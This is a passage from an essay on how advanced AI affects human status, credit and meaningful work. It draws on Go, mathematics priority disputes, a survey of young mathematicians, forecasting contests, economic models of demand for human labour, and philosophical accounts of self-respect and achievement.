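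Lee stopped playing professionally in November 2019. He said that even if he became number one, he would not be at the top, because there was now an opponent nobody could defeat. The essay *When does AI threaten the meaning of human activities?* quotes him telling the New York Times in 2024, "I could no longer enjoy the game. So I retired."

Lee's case shows that a player can lose his reason to compete even when fans would still watch him. He wanted to be the best at Go, and being the best human was not enough for him. But this is only one case, and Lee may have had other reasons to retire. He was 36, an age at which most top Go players are past their peak, and he had a long-running dispute with the Korean Go association. The Chinese champion Ke Jie lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017 and kept competing. So few people reach this level that their reactions are weak evidence of how an ordinary professional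 would feel.

### Famous problems and disputed credit

Mathematicians went through a similar change within months. According to Smithsonian Magazine, an OpenAI model solved a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used one of its models to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra.

In September OpenAI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the question was whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Another model then took 17 hours to write the proof in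 Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

In November, Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude for about six weeks, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that the proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had guessed that humans and AI would prove it around 2050.

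OpenAI's staff still contributed to these results by choosing the problems, assigning different versions to different groups of agents and prompting them with the most useful ideas from other groups. So AI has overtaken humans in a large part of mathematics, finding hard proofs quickly, but not in all of it.

The fluid-flow results led to a dispute over who had done what first. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had worked privately for about a year, using models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By late August they had a checked proof of breakdown for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, again with a smooth outside force. OpenAI says it began its own effort on 1 September after hearing rumours of their progress.

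Buckmaster and Alpöge announced their results just before midnight on 7 September, about 12 hours before OpenAI announced its own. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, they had wanted more time to write up the work properly, and Buckmaster apologised for one of the papers being "AI slop". Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* says Buckmaster had believed the proof he was working on could be life-defining.

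OpenAI concedes that the pair were first with the forced Euler result and does not intend to claim the prize for Navier–Stokes. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. In September it thought it unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but could not rule it out. The two sides give different accounts of their private conversations, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026).

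Both teams also relied heavily on a method developed by two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. It combines an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows into one that breaks down. By 2023 they could do this for a version of the Euler equations, but only with a rough outside force, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. The AI-assisted teams took that last step. "It would have been nice to do this ourselves," Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine, and added that he was happy for Buckmaster.

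Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two Spaniards the heroes of the story. So mathematicians can still admire people who did not finish first. But that admiration depends on experts who know the history and are willing to tell it. A hiring committee in another field may see only whose name is on the theorem.

### Why an AI first uses up the credit

Priority is recognition for being the first to prove or discover something. It is strictly scarce because each result has only one first proof. A chess player who loses a title match can try to win the title a few years later, but a mathematician who is second to prove a theorem can never gain priority for it, even with a shorter or clearer proof.

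When one mathematician beats another to a proof, the credit at least helps the winner's career. If a company's AI system finds the proof first, other mathematicians lose the chance to be first, and the credit may go to the company, to the staff who ran the system or to nobody in particular.

Mathematics as a whole is still not zero-sum, because new problems keep arising. AI might even increase the number of results that humans can be the first to prove. That depends on how quickly AI solves the new problems itself, and on how much credit mathematicians give a colleague who found a proof with AI.

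The risk that somebody else will publish first affects a project even before anyone does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a proof would take a mathematician 24 months and that each month there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody else will publish it first with the help of AI. The mathematician's chance of still being first is 0.95²⁴, or about 29 per cent. For a three-month project it is 86 per cent. Long projects therefore lose most of their expected credit, even though they may be where a researcher learns the most.

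The Riemann hypothesis is an extreme example. Almost on the day of Alpöge's announcement, an Italian mathematician who had worked on the problem independently for nearly 12 years rushed out an unfinished manuscript. Even if the manuscript is correct, its author may get only part of the credit, or none.

Priority, or being first to prove a theorem, matters so much because universities have used it to decide whom to hire and promote. The German mathematician Moritz Kaßmann, quoted by DeepTech, says it was still the profession's central criterion for both until the end of August 2026. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, call this an "ownership culture" and expect AI to end it. They propose that universities judge candidates more by talks, discussion and oral examination. Established professors can probably welcome that at little risk to themselves, but a doctoral student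 may have chosen projects under the old criteria when universities have yet to adopt new ones.

### What young mathematicians say

For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) asked graduate students and postdoctoral researchers about their careers, their use of AI and the future of their field. They received 268 anonymous responses from nearly 60 institutions, most of them in the United States. About 85 per cent of respondents were graduate students.

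Of the 266 people who answered the question, 69.9 per cent said their chance of continuing in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) gives figures from the survey's charts for several other questions.

| Question | Negative answers | Positive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of staying in academic mathematics | 70% lower | 9% higher |
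| Getting a tenure-track job | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

In the survey, 86 people said they would be very unhappy if AI solved a problem they had worked on, and 6 said they would be very happy.

The form was open from 17 September, nine days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, to 8 October. Nearly everyone answered before OpenAI released solutions to hundreds more problems on 6 October, and everyone answered before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The mood may have worsened since, or people may have started to get used to the change.

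The sample could also be unrepresentative. The survey spread through departmental email lists, word of mouth and group chats, and worried people may have been more likely to reply. Brandenberger and her co-authors say that it was not a rigorous scientific exercise and that their own opinions may have affected the questions.

The main question also doesn't measure how far the probabilities fell. Someone who went from 90 to 85 per cent gave the same answer as someone who went from 90 to 10. If everyone who reported a fall lost 5 percentage points and nobody else changed, the average drop would be 3.5 points, but if they each lost 50, it would be 35. People who say they are less likely to stay may still stay, so hiring decisions and resignations over the next few years will be better evidence.

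The free-text answers are more useful for understanding what people think they have lost. One laboratory showed a visiting student a problem that its members had agreed to solve mostly without AI, and the student later sent the head of the laboratory an AI-generated proof. Other respondents have stopped discussing unfinished work or no longer list open problems at the end of their papers. One respondent had published write-ups of proofs found by AI and thought them good for a CV but was "not proud of them". This is a loss of achievement as well as credit, though how much it matters morally is a separate question.

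According to DeepTech, respondents most often said they did mathematics to understand a field deeply and to create or appreciate beauty, with solving problems in third place. AI doesn't stop people from studying the theorems they want to understand. One respondent was fairly relaxed about AI because they had only ever wanted to know the answers.

Most of them were less motivated, partly because paid jobs in understanding mathematics have depended on being first to prove results, and partly because many mathematicians gain understanding by searching for a proof. One compared an AI proof to a solid bridge between two mountain peaks, which people can cross without ever touching the rock in the valley or knowing why the bridge had to be there.

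Some senior mathematicians suggest that humans could turn to "proof digestion", which means explaining machine proofs in talks, surveys and textbooks. DeepTech reports that more than half of respondents would not want a career in mathematics if this became the main creative task. One respondent found it hard to imagine anyone paying for it on a large scale.

### Forecasting, where the lead is still narrow

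Metaculus, a website where people estimate the chances of future events, runs the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to both humans and AI systems. On 20 August 2026, an AI system led the summer Cup, with humans second and third (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). When the contest ended in September, AI systems had taken the top two places, the first time an AI had won (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026).

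AI does not yet clearly forecast better than every human. In a separate comparison on questions from the same summer, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a gap this small could easily be chance. Four of the professionals also outscored every individual AI system. The human team had led by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025, so its lead almost disappeared within about a year.

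It is too early to tell whether people will stop entering. The next Cup has a $5,000 prize pool, and Metaculus (2026) advertises it as a match between its community and a human guest forecaster. But it opened on 28 August, before AI had won the previous Cup.

People also use forecasts to make money. Traders have little reason to care who made a forecast, so they would presumably choose a machine's over a human's if it were more accurate. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder who said his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. Such stories come from the winners, so they don't show how well a typical system does.

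### Whether people value the contest or the result

These cases suggest that a stronger machine changes little when spectators value the contest between humans, which a machine can't give them. But people who value the result lose their reason for wanting a human in the role once a machine produces that result better or more cheaply.

One way to tell these situations apart is to ask what would happen if a machine secretly did the work equally well. Chess fans who learned that a grandmaster had used a program would feel cheated, and the organisers would disqualify the player. A trader would still keep the profits after people learned that the forecasts came from a machine.

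Mathematicians disagree about whether mathematics exists to produce truths or is a human practice. In *Navigating the AI crisis*, Aougab (2026) describes the first view, under which society should divide its money for mathematics among people and machines according to how many truths each can produce. He rejects this view and regards mathematics as a human practice by definition. If funders agree with him, better machines are no reason to employ fewer mathematicians. If they mainly want theorems, they may compare $2,000 worth of AI use with a $40,000-a-year research post, as one survey respondent feared.

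Illustration is a mixed case. A collector may want a painting because a particular person made it, while a magazine may only need a suitable picture by its deadline. Translation is valued more for the result, since most readers of a manual or a contract never learn the translator's name. If the explanation is right, translators should lose work sooner than illustrators. In January 2024, the Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed 787 members, and 36 per cent of translators and 26 per cent of illustrators said they had already lost work to generative AI. The difference is in the expected direction, but people who had lost work may have been more likely to reply, and machine translation had also been good for longer than AI image generation.

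Teaching is a less clear case. Parents and pupils want good exam results, which a machine tutor might provide, but pupils may also work harder for a teacher who knows them. Etingof and Gerovitch point out that universities still teach in person, even though students have had excellent texts and lectures online for years and, more recently, AI tutors. They attribute this partly to people's social nature and partly to institutional inertia, which protects jobs whether or not students learn more. But one survey respondent had noticed professors referring students to AI when the students wanted help from a person, which may, if it happens often enough, persuade students that they don't need a teacher.

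This also explains why chess is poor evidence that there is nothing to fear, because hardly anybody ever paid a grandmaster out of a need to know the best move. The German Mathematical Society has also objected to the comparison with chess, but its reason was that mathematics is not a closed system that training can exhaust. Even if that is true, AI doesn't have to exhaust mathematics to reach a particular theorem before a human does.

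Even in chess, human competition depends on keeping programs out. Correspondence players have days for each move and may consult programs, and nearly all their games at the highest level now end in draws. Over-the-board tournaments ban such help, so their results still depend on the players.

The region wants flood gates inspected so that the water stays out, and people don't watch the inspections for entertainment. The agency's cable expert is therefore more like a translator, who is valued for the result, than a chess grandmaster. Chess has millions of fans who enjoy seeing how well a person can play. The yearly prize could also survive as a contest between humans, but its audience is 39 colleagues, who may care more about whether the gate works.

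## Predicting what people will compete for next

If a machine inspects flood gates better than the agency's best engineer, inspecting gates well will no longer earn anyone much standing. People will presumably still want standing and look for it elsewhere. Veblen thought the desire to excel others would keep a rich society dissatisfied, and some economists and philosophers expect the same desire to keep people employed by creating jobs. Cheap things don't set anyone apart, so they expect people who want to stand out to pay for something machines can't supply, most obviously another person's time.

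### A machine that makes everything free

The economist Vincenzo Alfano and the political philosopher Pietro Maffettone made this argument in 2025 with a thought experiment about an "all you can want machine", which produces goods and services at no cost.

In the first phase, only some people have the machine. They use it for the most popular goods, whose prices fall towards zero. Work that the machine has not yet taken over becomes expensive by comparison, an effect named after the economist William Baumol. Playing a string quartet takes as many players and minutes as it ever did, but the players' pay has to keep up with pay in industries where each worker now produces far more. Labour may therefore become more expensive, and employers may want less of it.

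In the second phase, everyone has the machine. All prices drop to zero and firms have no reason to exist. Prada trainers, which sold for €870, no longer show that the wearer is rich, because any neighbour can have a perfect copy. But a day still has only 24 hours, and Alfano and Maffettone conclude that people would want versions of goods that contain human time, as some already do with handmade furniture. The makers could get everything else free, so buyers would have to offer their own time in exchange. Since a barber who wants a hand-carved chair may not find a carver who wants a haircut, there would still be money and a labour market.

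They concede that the argument fails if machines can copy human beings. The argument also requires that other people can tell human work from machine work, which may be hard. In one of their own examples, the shirtmaker Charles Tyrwhitt will embroider a customer's initials on a machine-made shirt, which helps it pass for handmade.

Even if Alfano and Maffettone are right about jobs, the total amount of status would not increase. Suppose 1,000 people each sell 20 hours of their time a week. Someone who buys 200 hours stands out, but leaves the other 999 with an average of about 19.8 hours each. If everyone works twice as long to buy twice as many hours, nobody gains status. There would be plenty of work, but some of it would raise nobody's position, like everyone standing on tiptoe in Hirsch's example.

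### Why richer people might buy more human work

In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas reaches a similar conclusion from economic history. His relational sector consists of work whose value depends on a human being having done it, and includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality as well as art. He opens with Starbucks, which could automate most of its coffee-making. The company tried running its cafés with more machines and fewer people, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas.

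In 1900 about 40 per cent of American workers farmed, and today fewer than 2 per cent do. Food became cheap, but people can only eat so much, so spending and jobs moved to manufacturing and later to services. Imas relies on estimates by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that over 75 per cent of such shifts are explained by income effects, which are changes in what people buy because they have become richer. Changes in relative prices explain about a quarter.

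To illustrate the income effect, suppose a household earns 50,000, spends 10,000 of it on relational goods, and increases that spending by 1.5 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in income. If its income doubles, it will spend about 28,300 on relational goods, and their share of its budget will rise from 20 to 28 per cent. Cheaper machine-made goods have much the same effect as a raise, because the same pay buys more. American spending data fit this pattern. In 2022 the richest fifth of households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the ratio was much larger for categories such as restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

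People might still eventually have enough of these things too. Imas thinks this will not happen soon because of what the literary scholar René Girard called mimetic desire, in which people want things partly because others want them, and more so when those others can't have them. Making everyone richer can't easily satisfy a desire to have what others lack.

Imas claims that spending and jobs will move towards the relational sector, and that labour will keep a substantial share of national income. He does not claim that this share will rise, or even hold steady. A smaller share need not mean lower pay. If national income grew tenfold while labour's share fell from 60 to 20 per cent, workers would together earn more than three times as much as before. Imas is less hopeful about poorer countries, whose economies depend on producing commodities for rich ones.

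The history is better evidence for income effects than for mimetic desire. A family that spends its first spare money on better care for a grandmother can benefit even if every other family does the same. So demand for human work could grow even if status had little to do with it, and the claim about status needs separate evidence.

### Paying more because others go without

Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, tested whether people value a thing more when others want it and can't get it. In their model, a person would pay

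own value + α × (the keenest excluded person's value − own value),

where α measures how much the person enjoys others' unmet desire. The second part counts only if the excluded person wants the thing more. Suppose a T-shirt is worth $4 to a buyer, α is 0.5, and someone who can't buy it would have valued it at $9. The buyer would then pay $6.50.

The first experiment had 118 participants in groups of four, six or eight. Each wrote down the most they would pay for a T-shirt designed for the laboratory. The experimenter then drew a random price, and everyone who had written a higher figure bought at that price, so nobody gained by understating. In some groups, the experimenter first rolled a die to bar one to three people from buying. The median bid was $2.50 when everyone could buy and $5 when some could not.

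To find the reason, a later experiment had participants bid online for a print of a painting by one of the researchers, knowing that coin flips might bar up to three other people. When participants knew that the others wanted the print at least as much as they did, the average bid rose by 68 cents, from $3.67, as the number at risk of being barred went from one to three. When they knew that the others wanted it no more than they did, the number made no significant difference. About half of the first group bid more as the number at risk grew, but a fifth bid less.

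In the last experiment, 100 people each gave two bids for the print, one that applied if everyone could buy it and one that applied if a computer let only 60 of them buy it. The median bid was $4 without exclusion and $6 with it. Imas's essay describes this as nearly a doubling, but bids nearly doubled only among the 53 per cent who bid more under exclusion. Still, a seller whose costs were at least $2 a print would have made more profit by turning away 40 customers at random.

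The buyers were anonymous, so they were not showing off to each other. But the sums were small, and nothing in these experiments depended on human work. A company could do the same with machine-made prints by producing only one of each.

New work by Imas and Graelin Mandel suggests that the trick would work less well. People bid for art prints described as involving more or less AI. Being the only copy, instead of one of many, added 44 per cent to the value of human-made art but only 21 per cent to that of AI-generated art. Imas thinks people see AI art as endlessly reproducible, however few copies the seller promises to make. The essay doesn't give the number of bidders, so it is hard to judge how precise these figures are.

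Other evidence suggests that people will not pay extra for every kind of human work. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025), 654 people assessed a short story labelled as written by a human or by AI, and said how much they would pay or work to finish reading it. Porter (2025), in *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?*, quotes the researchers' conclusion that many consumers seem "unwilling to put their money where their beliefs are". This fits Imas and Mandel's result better than it first appears to, because anyone can copy a story, so reading one excludes nobody. The premium may be limited to things that can be unique, such as a painting or an hour with a particular teacher.

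The premium on human-made work may also depend on having AI work to compare it with. In experiments described by Columbia Business School, people usually could not tell human-made pictures from AI-generated ones, but they valued the human-made ones more when they saw them beside pictures labelled as AI. If so, the spread of AI art could help human artists, provided buyers trust the labels.

### New products and limited hours

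Philip Trammell, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), starts with the best case for human work and then explains why he doubts it. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human work. Machines can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human work only 1. But as K grows, another machine-made good adds almost nothing, so its price collapses, while human work remains scarce. With L fixed at 1, labour's share of spending approaches 100 per cent.

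Trammell objects that the range of machine-made goods won't stay fixed. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would end up with all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted, and would spend nearly everything else on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, which no number of horses can replace. He replaces the first part of the formula with N(1 − e^(−K/N)), where N is the limit on what machines can provide, and new inventions raise N. The table compares labour's share of spending when the range of goods is fixed with its share when inventions raise N as fast as K grows.

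| Machine-made goods, K | Labour's share, fixed range of goods | Labour's share, new goods keep arriving (N = K) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 33% |
| 5 | 52% | 17% |
| 10 | 99% | 9% |

The same assumption about human work therefore leads to opposite results, depending on how fast new products arrive. Trammell's modern example is Coca-Cola. Its original drink fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today, while soda sales per person grew several times over. The drink's share fell because other companies kept inventing alternatives, not because drinkers had turned against it.

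He adds that enjoying human work takes up the customer's time. Someone who watches a play performed by people gives up an evening of machine-made entertainment, and if that entertainment becomes good enough, the play may not be worth watching even for free. Rich people may also stop competing through what they buy and compete over who owns the most. If two of them each reinvested everything to stay ahead of the other, they could in principle drive labour's share of income to almost nothing.

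Imas replies that performers and artisans are the wrong test, because the relational sector also includes education, care and hospitality, which together employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. He adds that today's billionaires can buy any machine-made product but still spend heavily on handmade clothes and personal service. Trammell answers that their spending shows what rich people want from today's products, but is little evidence of what they will want once there are better ones.

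Trammell makes the stronger argument about labour's long-run share. But a small share could still pay for many jobs, and the number of jobs matters more to people who want a role. The figure of 50 million is probably too high, because nurses and teachers now also do work that machines may take over, such as reading scans and marking essays. Nobody knows how much people would pay for the company and attention that nurses and teachers would still provide.

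### Being hired as a mark of someone else's rank

The jobs that status seeking creates may also be poor sources of purpose. A hospice nurse matters to a frightened patient whether or not other patients have a nurse, while an extra footman matters mainly because he gives his employer more footmen than the neighbours have. Employers need a human for this kind of display, so no machine can replace the footman, but almost any other person could.

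Alfano and Maffettone are fairly relaxed about this worry. In their imagined world, people could turn down bad jobs because the machine already provides for them, and some workers might find purpose in satisfying other people's wants, including their want for status. They point out that much work in rich countries already serves people who have more than enough.

That answer depends heavily on everyone having the machine. Suppose 1 per cent of people own the machines and only they can pay others, so each must employ 99 people to keep everyone in work. If each employee works 40 hours a week, the staff work 3,960 hours in total, enough to keep about 24 people on duty around the clock. The owner could not talk to most of them. Many would be employed only to be present, and they could not easily refuse.

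### When relationships decide everything

Clara Collier, in *After Work, We’ll Have Each Other*, expects relationships to matter more after AI and does not welcome the change. She looks at three groups who did not get their standing from work.

At the court of Louis XIV, the duc de Saint-Simon spent much of his life disputing matters such as whether magistrates could wear a certain headdress in front of dukes. Courtiers went to the theatre to see who else was there. In an American city in the early 1980s, upper-class women who didn't need to earn money spent their time raising funds for operas and hospitals. About a third disliked it but felt obliged, and few cared much whether it achieved anything. "It's that illusion of being useful that's satisfying," one said. Working-class Italian Americans in Boston's West End in the 1950s had jobs, but their standing came from a close circle of relatives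 and childhood friends. They enjoyed warm company, bullied boys who did too well at school, and distrusted leaders so much that they failed to organise when the city decided to demolish their neighbourhood.

Collier concludes that people who get their dignity from belonging to a group start to police who belongs. Paid work offers another route to respect, through skills and contributions that strangers can recognise. She cites life stories that the American government collected in the late 1930s from thousands of people, most of them elderly. Work featured as prominently in these stories as family and community, and the people who told them valued pride in a job well done and recognition from bosses and colleagues more than a sense of vocation.

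Three chosen cases can't establish a general law, and all three groups inherited their customs from older societies. Collier also notes that the ambitious West Enders had already moved away. Her argument applies less to a nurse who qualifies by examination and looks after strangers than to a companion who gets the job through a cousin. Much of Imas's relational sector could consist of jobs like the nurse's. But if AI makes technical skill hard to judge or no longer worth paying for, employers may choose people they know instead. At the agency, an engineer who gets on with the director could become head that way.

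### Many hierarchies or one

In Vlad Tarko's model, markets tend to split the worst hierarchies into competing ones, whereas governments often protect a single one. The courtiers at Versailles, for example, had only one ranking worth climbing. According to the abstract of his paper, the model includes how suppliers respond when the price of a positional good changes. If membership of a city's one grand club becomes very expensive, somebody can make money by opening a rival club for people with different tastes, and being turned away from the first then matters less. Tarko also expects markets to eliminate some positional goods and to turn the most damaging contests into more beneficial ones.

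Julia Willemyns, in *At least you're likable*, gives a reason to expect more hierarchies after AI. People mostly compete within their own field, so a junior academic doesn't envy a hedge fund manager. The internet let small groups of enthusiasts find each other, and AI may make it cheap to produce things for them. But she warns that a small field can still have a steep hierarchy, since the best reviewer of fountain pens doesn't have to share the audience with the tenth best. So splitting one contest into many may produce more winners without making losing any less harsh.

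*A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling* (Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) simulated how such groups might form. AI agents with invented personalities shopped for five simulated days and went on first dates, where they could see what their partners were wearing. Prices of luxury goods rose when the agents went on these dates and stayed flat when they did not, and the same happened with made-up brands. When the researchers added influencers who disapproved of the wrong choices, the agents split into distinct subcultures. This shows that rival status symbols can arise without anyone designing the whole system, but the agents had learned from human writing, in which people often admire luxury goods.

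The opposite fear is that one ranking will absorb the rest. Willemyns discusses likeability, using "Nosedive", an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which everyone rates everyone else out of five and the average decides how well a person lives. She doubts that this will happen, but accepts that some rankings, such as wealth and to some extent fame, carry over from one field to another. Wealth seems a more serious candidate than likeability. A rich person can buy a football club or a newspaper and gain status in that field, whereas a waiter's reputation for charm usually doesn't spread beyond the restaurant. That would change if employers began to share customer ratings, because the waiter's next employer could then see the ratings from one bad evening.

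### What would settle it

Most of these predictions concern a world that does not exist yet, but some of them should show up early.

| Prediction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Status seeking creates demand for human work | Parents pay extra for a human tutor, and pay less once the neighbours have one too | They pay no extra, or pay the same whoever else has one |
| Spending moves to the relational sector as AI makes people richer | Its share of a whole country's spending rises over time | Its share falls as new machine-made goods appear, even if the rich still spend the most on it |
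| Work done for someone else's rank gives little purpose | Household staff hired for show feel less useful than carers with similar pay and hours | The two groups feel equally useful |
| Relationships replace skill as the way to get ahead | Employers fill more jobs through friends and family | Open competitions and qualifications still decide who gets relational jobs |
| Markets split hierarchies instead of merging them | People's places in different rankings become less closely related | The same people increasingly lead in wealth, popularity and professional respect |

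The director can run a small version of the last test. After the system has been in use for a year, each engineer could privately name the colleagues whose technical judgment they trust, the ones they would send to calm an angry mayor, and the ones they would want to train a new recruit. With 40 engineers, the five most often named for one quality would include, on average, fewer than one of the top five for another if the two qualities were unrelated. An overlap of four would suggest that both lists reflected a single ranking, perhaps of likeability.

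## Deciding which losses matter morally

Suppose the AI system makes the agency's weaker engineers nearly as good as its best one. The best engineer has lost a lead she valued, but she works as well as ever, and the region's bridges are safer. Whether the director should do anything for her depends on whether losing a lead over other people is a harm or only a disappointment. The cable expert raises a different problem, because people no longer need the expert's help.

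### Why a lost lead might not count

The economist John Harsanyi gave a well-known reason for not counting some losses. He was a utilitarian who judged policies by how far they satisfy people's preferences, counting everyone equally. But in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) he excluded antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy and malice, while still giving equal weight to the other preferences of people who have them. He reasoned that utilitarians want to satisfy preferences out of goodwill towards people, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt another.

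Excluding some preferences can reverse a verdict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that levelling makes each of the 20 weaker engineers better off by 4, while each of the 20 stronger ones loses 5 because they are no longer far ahead. The engineers are worse off by 20 in total if every preference counts, but better off by 80 if the wish to be ahead is excluded.

It is less clear that the wish to be ahead is antisocial. People who pay more for a print because others can't have it may come close to what Harsanyi had in mind. A runner who wants to win also needs the others to finish behind her, but she would usually rather beat them at their best. Motives are often mixed, as when an engineer wants a head post partly to outrank a rival and partly to get a dangerous bridge repaired sooner. *The status struggle* (2008) rejects judging positional competition by people's motives, because the wish for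 status is hard to separate from other reasons for wanting something. The director has the same difficulty, and would do better to ask what the engineer's colleagues would lose if she regained her lead.

Many egalitarians would welcome the smaller gap. Parfit (1997) distinguished the view that inequality is bad in itself from the view that benefits to the worse off matter more. People with either view can be pleased that the weaker engineers have improved. They disagree about a director who gets an equally small gap by barring the best engineers from using the system. The first view implies that this is good in at least one way, even though nobody's work gets better. The levelling-down objection is that such a change isn't good in any way, and Parfit concluded that priority for the worse off is the better account of what matters.

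### Self-respect and the next comparison

The philosopher John Rawls gave a reason to take some comparisons seriously. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he counted the social bases of self-respect among the most important goods a just society distributes, because people without self-respect see little point in pursuing anything else. In a passage that Cass quotes, he defined self-respect as a "secure conviction" that one's plan of life is worth carrying out, and confidence in one's ability to do so. Harsanyi excluded envy altogether, but Rawls thought envy excusable when someone's position is so much worse than other people's that it wounds their self-respect.

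On Rawls's account, the director should worry less about who ranks first than about whether engineers at any rank can still think their work is worth doing. An engineer who falls from first to fifth usually still can. But if people came to regard engineering as obsolete, that might threaten the fifth-best engineer's self-respect as much as the best engineer's.

People can also lose their place in a group without feeling any worse about themselves. Others may no longer take them seriously or see them as possible colleagues or friends. Cass uses Adam Smith's example of the linen shirt. The Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without one, but a day-labourer in Smith's Europe would have been ashamed to appear in public without it. An engineer whose colleagues stop inviting her to meetings because an AI system can supply an opinion like hers has lost her place in this way, even if she is glad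 of the free time.

Robert Nozick thought comparison is much harder to escape. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a man in an isolated mountain village who can sink 15 out of 150 basketball shots, while everyone else there can sink only one. The man thinks he is very good at it until Jerry West, a professional star, comes along. Leon Trotsky had predicted that under communism the average person would rise to the level of Aristotle or Goethe. Nozick replied that the average person would then not feel especially good at anything, because people judge themselves by how they differ from others.

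If Nozick was right, making people equal in one respect leads them to compare themselves in another. The agency's engineers might stop comparing their reports and start comparing how well they handle an angry mayor. Nozick added that the fewer things people compare, the harder it is for each of them to find one in which they do well. Suppose the 40 engineers compare themselves in eight ways and the rankings are unrelated. Each engineer has a (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256, chance of being in the lower half of all eight, so probably none of them is. If AI makes everyone equal in six of the eight, about ten engineers will be in the lower half of both remaining rankings. If only one ranking is left, 20 will be in its lower half.

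Nozick's argument is weaker for pride that doesn't depend on other people. Cordasco and Véliz (2025), in *Self-Esteem and Technological Unemployment*, define self-esteem as the ability to take pride in one's attainments or advantages, and only advantages require a comparison. An engineer can be proud that her bridge has stood for 30 years without knowing how long other people's bridges have stood. Even if everyone needs to be ahead at something, that need gives the director no reason to protect one engineer's lead over a colleague who also needs to be ahead.

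### Whether holding back the best helps the rest

Brighouse and Swift argue that people who care only about the worse off also have reason to level down positional goods. If such a good is worth less to a person when others have more of it, taking some from those with the most can benefit those with the least.

Suppose, for example, that each side's chance of winning a court case equals its share of the two lawyers' combined skill. If a tenant's lawyer has a skill of 4 and the landlord's has a skill of 8, the tenant wins one time in three. If a rule limits both sides to a skill of 4, the tenant wins half the time with the same lawyer.

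Tyssedal uses his example of a society with ten people and three attractive jobs to argue that the claim does not hold in general. If the government narrows the gaps in education without changing anyone's rank, the same three people get the jobs. If it brings everyone down to the level of the least educated, employers can no longer choose by education and must choose some other way, which may or may not favour the people who used to miss out. Tyssedal thinks the mere possibility of doing better is too slight to count as a benefit.

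That seems hasty, since if employers drew lots, each of the seven people who used to miss out would have a 30 per cent chance of being hired. But the lottery would produce that benefit, and employers could hold one without taking away anybody's education. If they hired their friends instead, the same three people might be hired again.

The size of the gap affects the result in court, while only the order matters in the queue for jobs. Barring the best engineers from the AI system would not create a third head post, and it could make the bridges less safe. At most it would improve a weaker candidate's chances by reducing a stronger one's. Some limits make sense for another reason. Tyssedal supports limits on campaign money because elections should be decided by candidates and their programmes. The agency might similarly keep AI out of an interview meant to show what a candidate knows.

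Cass defends a narrower version of Brighouse and Swift's claim, limited to people's standing as citizens. Employers can help people with less education by giving less weight to degrees, without reducing anyone else's education. But citizens can't be equals while some of them keep a higher rank, so the people at the top have to give up that rank.

### What happens to achievement

People can also lose something valuable at work that has nothing to do with rank. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, argue that automation can deprive workers of achievement, which they consider a key part of meaningful work. They weigh four conditions together when they judge how great an achievement is:

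1. **The value of the result.** A more valuable result makes for a greater achievement, though winning at Go can count even if it does the world neither good nor harm.
2. **The person's causal contribution.** It has to be significant and not mainly luck, so a lottery winner hasn't achieved their wealth.
3. **The cost to the person.** Effort, time and stress all count, including past training. A professional may find a marathon easier than an amateur does, but has paid for that with years of practice. Making a task harder for no reason adds nothing.
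4. **Whether the person acted voluntarily.** Free choice adds to an achievement, but someone forced at gunpoint to finish a marathon has still achieved something.

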